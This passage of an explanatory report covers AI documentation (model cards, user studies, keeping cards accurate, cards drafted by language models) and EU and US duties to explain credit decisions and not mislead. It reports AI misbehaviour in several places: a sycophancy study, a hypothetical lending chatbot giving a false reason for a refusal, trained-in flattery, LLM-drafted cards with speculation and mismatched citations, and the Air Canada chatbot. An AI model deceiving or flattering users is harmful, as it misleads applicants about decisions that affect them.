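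Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs was still among the top scorers in 2025, but it no longer disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, as it had in 2024. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so a buyer can't rule out that a model had seen some of the answers. There seems to be no 2026 edition yet, so the index can't show whether the AI laws that have since taken effect have made a difference.

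The three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses. They may score higher because business customers ask for more documentation. If so, the lender should ask for the documents it needs before signing a contract.

### Whether documents change what readers understand or do

Most people who use AI have never heard of these documents. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. Only 32% of the users knew of model cards and 29% of system cards, compared with 76% and 73% of the builders. Users who knew of system cards also found them less useful than builders did.

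Yet users want some of what the cards contain. Participants chose the three kinds of information they would find most useful in a given situation. For a low-stakes question, 12% chose limits on what the system should be used for, compared with 44% for a question about health. The lender should therefore show applicants the relevant limit when they receive a decision, instead of linking to the card from the bottom of its website.

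A short document can help people use the information in it. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested a card that sets out an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards in plain language. They had 235 people read about two imaginary systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates. Each person read the card for one system and a full report for the other, then wrote an email recommending or opposing each system. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which document each writer had read, rated the emails from 1 to 5.

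| | Email quality with report | Email quality with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The improvement is large, but a good rating required specific arguments about topics such as risks and safeguards, which the card made easy to find and repeat. The choice had no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the card led to better decisions. There was also no comparison group that wrote emails without a document. Bogucka and colleagues cite a study by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found short model cards easier to understand than long ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short ones.

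Some researchers want to go further and reduce a card to a label like those on washing machines, with grades for qualities such as accuracy and energy use. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed such labels to 16 people, nearly all with practical experience of AI. The participants liked the simplicity, but some misunderstood parts of the labels, and their trust depended partly on who had issued the labels. Earlier studies had mixed results on whether labels raise trust. For the scoring model, a single grade for accuracy would have the same fault as "92% right".

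Warning labels can change what people think of a system without changing how it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a permanent banner saying it was an AI. Others saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, in some cases with a sentence about the harm this does to relationships and well-being. The explicit warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was. No banner reliably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, though the results don't rule out a small benefit.

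The banner gave people no way to tell which of the chatbot's statements to doubt, whereas the impact card gave them facts for a particular task. That may explain the different results, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly. There also seems to be no experiment on whether deployers who read a model card use the model more appropriately. The lender could run a small one itself by giving half of its loan officers the new instruction and the other half the old manual, then counting how many in each group send an invented self-employed applicant's file for review.

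### Keeping documents true

A card can become false without anyone editing it. The people responsible should check it whenever one of these things happens:

- The developer retrains the model or changes the information it uses.
- The deployer changes a setting, an instruction or the group of people it serves.
- A test, audit or complaint reveals a failure that isn't on the card.
- Staff or customers start using the system for something new.
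- The review date arrives.

Changes by the deployer are easy to overlook. Suppose the lender lowers its limit from 20% to 15%. The model hasn't changed, so the software firm has no reason to revise anything. But the results on the card assume a limit of 20%. The lender will now refuse more applicants, in addition to everyone it would have refused before, so the 28% on the card is probably too low.

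Retraining causes a different problem. Suppose the firm adds thousands of self-employed borrowers to the training data for version 3.3. In the same test, the model's accuracy rises from 71% to 84% for self-employed borrowers and falls from 92.9% to 92% for salaried borrowers. Overall accuracy falls from 92% to 91.7%, so anyone watching only that figure would think almost nothing had changed. But if the firm keeps following the old instruction, it may send more self-employed applicants to senior officers than necessary, and the model makes 84 more mistakes about salaried borrowers in the test.

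Mamirov and colleagues found that major model updates rarely lead to updated documentation. Gebru and colleagues had asked for a new datasheet with every new version of a dataset, and *Blueprints of Trust* calls for "living" system cards with a history of changes and repaired hazards, like software change logs.

Some AI companies now publish such logs. A day after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to that model but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. In June, two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected a model's name on several charts. In September, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings. This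 last correction matters most for users because it changes what they can conclude from the same test results.

A change log informs only people who come back to read it. The software firm should therefore write to every lender that uses the model, and the lender should write to anyone whom the error may have harmed. If it refused self-employed applicants on the score alone before it received the new card, it could send them this:

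> On 14 September we learned that our scoring system wrongly refuses self-employed people more often than others. We used it when we refused your application on 3 June. A loan officer is reviewing your application and will write to you by 30 October. You don't need to do anything.

The letter includes the date of the decision so she knows which application it concerns, and it doesn't rely on her to ask for a review.

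### Cards drafted by language models

Language models can take over some of this work. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) first had a language model reorganise 48 existing model cards into a standard template. In the median card, only 4.5% of the original pieces of information were missing, and 1.9% of sections contained misplaced content.

Writing cards from scratch was harder. Toma and colleagues gave a language model research papers and technical files about the same 48 models. Twenty-six of the resulting cards were entirely correct, and most of the others had only one or two faulty sections. The errors came mainly from speculation and from citations that didn't match the text. The drafts differed most from the human-written cards in the sections that require judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, which deployers need most.

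Current language models would probably make fewer mistakes, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which reorganised the cards, is several generations old. But the 48 models were popular and unusually well documented, and the papers about them contributed most to the quality of the drafts. The lender's scoring model has no such paper, and a language model can't report the result for self-employed borrowers if nobody has calculated it.

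Gebru and colleagues also opposed automating datasheets because they wanted a dataset's creators to think about its problems while answering the questions, and perhaps change the data as a result. The software firm could let a language model format the card and check it for missing sections, while the person responsible writes the excluded uses and known failures.

### A checklist for judging a card

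1. Does the card name the version you are using, its date and a person who will answer questions?
2. Is your use among the intended ones, and do the excluded uses include mistakes that people would really make?
3. Who was in the test data, and who among your own users was missing from it?
4. Does the card give results for each important group, with the number of cases and each kind of error?
5. How well would a trivial rule, such as approving everyone, have done in the same test?
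6. Which settings do the results assume, and are yours the same?
7. Are the known failures specific enough to act on? "May make mistakes" is not.
8. Does each serious failure also appear in the instructions for staff and in what affected people read?
9. Is there a record of changes, and will the developer write to you about the next one?

A deployer shouldn't rely on the answers alone. The lender can run the model on a few hundred of its own past loans, including as many to self-employed borrowers as it can find, and compare the results with those on the card.

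## Meeting the legal duties to explain, disclose and not mislead

The law requires the lender to disclose some of what it should tell applicants anyway. In the European Union (EU), the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The United States has no general federal law on AI, but its older laws on credit and consumer protection apply to lenders whether or not they use AI.

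The AI Act takes effect in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act partly because technical standards were late and national governments were slow to set up supervision. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems. The Act's Annex III lists many of these, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness, such as the lender's scoring model. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

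| Provision | What it requires | Applies to the lender's systems from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | No harmful manipulation or deception | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50(1) | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Explaining decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026 on paper, but perhaps not in practice until 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Instructions for use, from developer to deployer | 2 December 2027 |
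| Article 26(11) | Telling applicants that a high-risk system helps to decide | 2 December 2027 |

### Not misleading people

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The distortion must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban covers only systems that meet all of these conditions, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

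Because of the words "or the effect", a company can't defend itself by showing that it never wanted to change anyone's behaviour. Recital 29, part of the Act's official introduction, adds that the company need not have intended the harm either. But "purposefully" still describes the technique, so Article 5 probably doesn't cover the chatbot's false reason about the refused applicant's job, which was an accident. Flattery is harder to classify because nobody at the AI company chose to flatter users, but training rewarded replies that did. The article doesn't settle whether a technique that a model learned this way is purposeful.

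The requirement of significant harm probably excludes more cases. Recital 29 mentions harm to financial interests, so a chatbot that pressed indebted people to take a more expensive loan secured on their cars might meet the requirement, but a postponed loan application probably would not be harmful enough. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced enforcement of the Act's prohibitions a year after they took effect, so it is hard to predict how strictly regulators will read them.

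An older EU law, the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, is more useful against ordinary false statements. It prohibits traders from giving consumers false information, or deceiving the average consumer, in a way likely to change what they decide to buy. The prohibition applies even without a manipulative technique or significant harm.

The American test is similar. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, set it out in a 1983 policy statement. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It has authority over most lenders that aren't banks, and other agencies enforce similar rules against banks.

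The lender's belief audit would be good evidence under this test. People who had read the chatbot's reply were more likely to believe the false reason, which suggests that the reply is misleading. They were also more likely to say they would wait to reapply, which suggests that the reply is material. The lender's lawyers may therefore worry that an audit creates evidence against the lender. But because intent doesn't matter, the lender can't protect itself by not knowing that the reply misleads people, and an audit lets it correct the reply before more people act on it.

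A general disclaimer is weak protection. Under the 1983 statement, accurate information in small print may not make up for a misleading headline, so a line at the bottom of the chat window saying "AI can make mistakes" would not necessarily excuse a false reason the system gives in the chat.

### Two cases and an inquiry

In 2025 the FTC settled a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent tests found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text, because Workado had trained it to judge academic writing. The settlement prohibits Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. No court ruled on the facts, but the case shows that the FTC expects a company's evidence to match the use it advertises. The software firm would run a similar risk if it advertised "92%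 right" to lenders whose customers are mostly self-employed.

One of the best-known rulings about a chatbot is a Canadian tribunal's 2024 decision against Air Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page that contradicted this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care but no intent to deceive. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

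Small-claims rulings don't bind other courts, and American or European judges could reason differently. But the case is a warning to any lender that hopes to correct its chatbot's mistakes by linking to a more accurate page.

The FTC has also begun to investigate the companies that develop the models. On 30 September, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the agency would examine AI firms including OpenAI and Anthropic. About two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing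 materials and privacy policies. On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

These demands for information are not findings that either company broke the law. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies promised with what their systems did, as it did with Workado.

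### Explaining a decision in the EU

Under the GDPR, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means must give that person "meaningful information about the logic involved". The person can also give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

A lender can't easily escape these duties by having an employee finalise each decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, under which a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. The invented lender calculates its own scores, but an officer who refuses everyone above the 20% limit adds just as little human judgement.

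In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what "meaningful information" requires. A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasons, the firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the score the firm sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

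An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had disclosed too little to CK, because she couldn't tell how it had arrived at its prediction. The Court of Justice likewise held that if the real result differed from the one sent to her, the firm had to explain how it had obtained the real one.

The Vienna court's expert wanted CK to receive far more: the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given to each fact about her, the exact ranges behind those values, and a year's list of scores calculated by the same rule. The Court of Justice held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would also fail to satisfy the GDPR, because neither is concise and intelligible.

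The firm owes her an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says this explanation must let people understand which of their data the firm used and how. A company can't use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse. The Court added that the national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have led to a different result.

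The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, so the chatbot's reply about the refused applicant's job doesn't satisfy the GDPR, however clear it is.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even for decisions that aren't fully automated. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. An applicant could use this right even if a loan officer had weighed the score against other evidence. She must believe that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

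It is unclear whether a credit applicant can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The amended *Article 113 Entry into force and application* lists the parts of the Act that legislators postponed, and Article 86 isn't among them, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk won't apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027, so the applicant may have to wait until then. No EU body seems to have said publicly which reading is right. The lender should answer requests for an explanation now, because other laws will usually require it to give the applicant a similar answer.

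One of those laws is the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. An applicant whom a lender assesses by automated processing can ask for a person to intervene, for a clear explanation of the assessment and its effect on the decision, and for a review. If the lender refuses her credit, it must tell her so without delay, and must also tell her about the automated processing and how to contest the decision.

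### Giving specific reasons in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

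A lender can't just write that an applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary on the regulation says the stated reasons must be factors the lender actually considered and must include every principal reason. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, told lenders they could not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by pointing to a complex algorithm.

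The regulation comes with a sample form that lists common reasons for lenders to tick. These include "Length of employment", which is the chatbot's false reason, and "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which is close to the true one. The lender therefore has to test the reasons on the scoring model before it ticks a box.

Unlike the GDPR, Regulation B doesn't require a lender to tell an applicant how or why a factor counted against her. The lender can tell her that her income was insufficient for the amount without mentioning that $8,000 would have been acceptable.

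### Informing deployers and users

Article 13 of the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and how people should oversee it. Where appropriate, they must also state how the system performs for the groups of people deployers will use it on. The software firm's model card already covers much of this, including the poor results for self-employed borrowers. Once the rules apply, the lender will have to follow the instructions and tell applicants that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

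The Act as adopted in 2024 largely exempted high-risk systems already in use when the rules began, unless their design later changed significantly. The law therefore may not force the software firm to document an old version, but the lender can require the documents in its contract. A contract is also the best way for an American lender to get them, because no general federal law requires developers to supply instructions for AI systems.

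The duty to identify a chatbot already applies in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with an AI. The notice must be clear and appear no later than the first interaction. The only exception relevant to a lender applies when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The lender could hardly rely on that exception if it called its chatbot "Emma, your lending adviser".

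"Provider" is roughly the Act's word for the developer, but it also covers a company that has someone else develop a system and puts it into service under its own name. A lender that builds a chatbot around a licensed language model and offers it under its own brand is therefore probably the chatbot's provider, and it can't leave the notice to the company that made the model.

Providers must also put machine-readable marks on much AI-generated text. According to the European Parliament, providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. These marks help software recognise the text, but an applicant cannot see them. Article 50 does not require the chatbot to disclose how often it is wrong or that the lender earns money from the loan it recommends, although consumer law may.

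The United States has no general federal rule that chatbots must identify themselves. California has prohibited undisclosed bots since 2019, but only where someone intends to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity in order to influence a purchase or a vote. A company that didn't intend customers to mistake its bot for an employee would not break that law, but it could still break the federal ban on deception if the mistake was reasonable and affected what customers did.

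### The dispute over the right to an explanation

For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it gave people only a limited right to general information about a system. Shortly before the AI Act was adopted, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc judged that opinion had shifted towards reading a right to an explanation into the GDPR. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* confirmed that the right exists, so the question now is whether it helps people.

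In 2017 Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive a right they don't have the time or expertise to use. CK's case supports them, because few people would pursue a dispute over a €10-a-month contract for as long as she did. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian court first ruled in her favour, and it left the final decision to the court in Vienna.

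A person who gets an explanation may still be unable to check it. The Vienna court asked whether the information had to be full enough for CK to check its accuracy herself. The Court of Justice didn't require that much. She can check the firm's data about her but can't rerun its model, so if it sends her a convincing but false explanation, she may never find out.

Defenders reply that people can't contest a decision if they don't know what it was based on. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that obscure algorithms leave consumers unable to challenge unfair or mistaken decisions and let deployers operate without adequate scrutiny. The Court of Justice likewise treated the explanation mainly as a means of exercising the right to contest a decision.

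The defenders have the better argument about mistakes in one person's case. If the lender had recorded the refused applicant's income wrongly, she could discover the error from an explanation that mentioned her income. She could also use a true counterfactual to ask for a smaller loan without going to court. But the critics are right about faults that affect whole groups, such as the scoring model's errors about self-employed borrowers. A regulator has to look for such patterns in the test results, so a right to individual explanations can't replace audits.

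Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold a formula than to refuse to explain a decision. Dun & Bradstreet argued that it had told CK all it could without revealing a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would endanger such secrets. The Court of Justice held that a country can't make this a general rule. A company that wants to withhold protected information must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests in each case.

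This protects the firm's formula from competitors, but a counterfactual can still reveal a threshold, as Martens and colleagues' bank example shows. With enough counterfactuals, a competitor could work out roughly how the model behaves, and a dishonest applicant could learn what to lie about. The lender can limit both risks by explaining decisions only on real applications and by verifying applicants' incomes. Neither risk justifies withholding what an applicant needs to know, since applicants can use an explanation honestly, for example by asking for a smaller loan.

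### What the refused applicant should receive

Suppose first that she lives in an EU country, where she asked the lender for €12,000 over four years.

| When | Who tells whom | What | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she applies | Lender to applicant | That an automated system decides, how it works in outline and what the result could mean for her | GDPR, Article 13 |
| At the start of the chat | Lender to applicant | That she is talking to an AI | AI Act, Article 50 |
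| Without delay after the refusal | Lender to applicant | The refusal, the use of automated processing, and how to get a human review or contest the decision | Consumer credit directive |
| Normally within a month of her request | Lender to applicant | Which of her data the system used, and how | GDPR, Article 15 |
| From 2 December 2027 | Software firm to lender | Instructions for use | AI Act, Article 13 |

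If she asks for an explanation, the lender could send her this:

> We refused your application because our software estimated that you were too likely to miss repayments. It used your income, your debts, the size and length of the loan, and your time in your job. The main reason was the size of the loan compared with your income. If you had asked for €8,000 over four years and nothing else had changed, we would have approved you. Your time in your job made almost no difference. If you think we are wrong, you can send us more information and ask a loan officer to review the decision.

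The reply leaves out the 20% limit and the decision trees. It corrects her belief about her job because the chatbot has already misled her. The list of data lets her spot a fact that the lender should not have used or may have recorded wrongly.

If she lives in the United States, the lender has fewer duties.

| When | Who tells whom | What | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days of a completed application | Lender to applicant | The refusal, with its specific principal reasons or her right to ask for them | Regulation B |
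| With the refusal, if a credit report contributed to it | Lender to applicant | The credit score it used, who supplied the report, and her rights to a free copy and to dispute errors | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| Whenever the chatbot replies | Lender to applicant | Nothing that is likely to mislead her about something that matters to her decision | FTC Act, or similar rules for banks |

For an American applicant, "Your income is too low for the amount you asked for" would probably be specific enough to satisfy Regulation B. The regulation doesn't require the lender to add that it would have approved $8,000, but the lender should do so because otherwise the applicant has to guess how much less to ask for.

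In both places, a correct letter doesn't excuse a false reply from the chatbot. An applicant may read in the letter that she asked for too large a loan, then read in the chatbot's reply that she was refused because she had been in her job for only eight months. She may believe the chatbot because it answered her own question. The lender's software should therefore make the chatbot repeat the letter's reasons word for word and send any further question about the decision to a loan officer.
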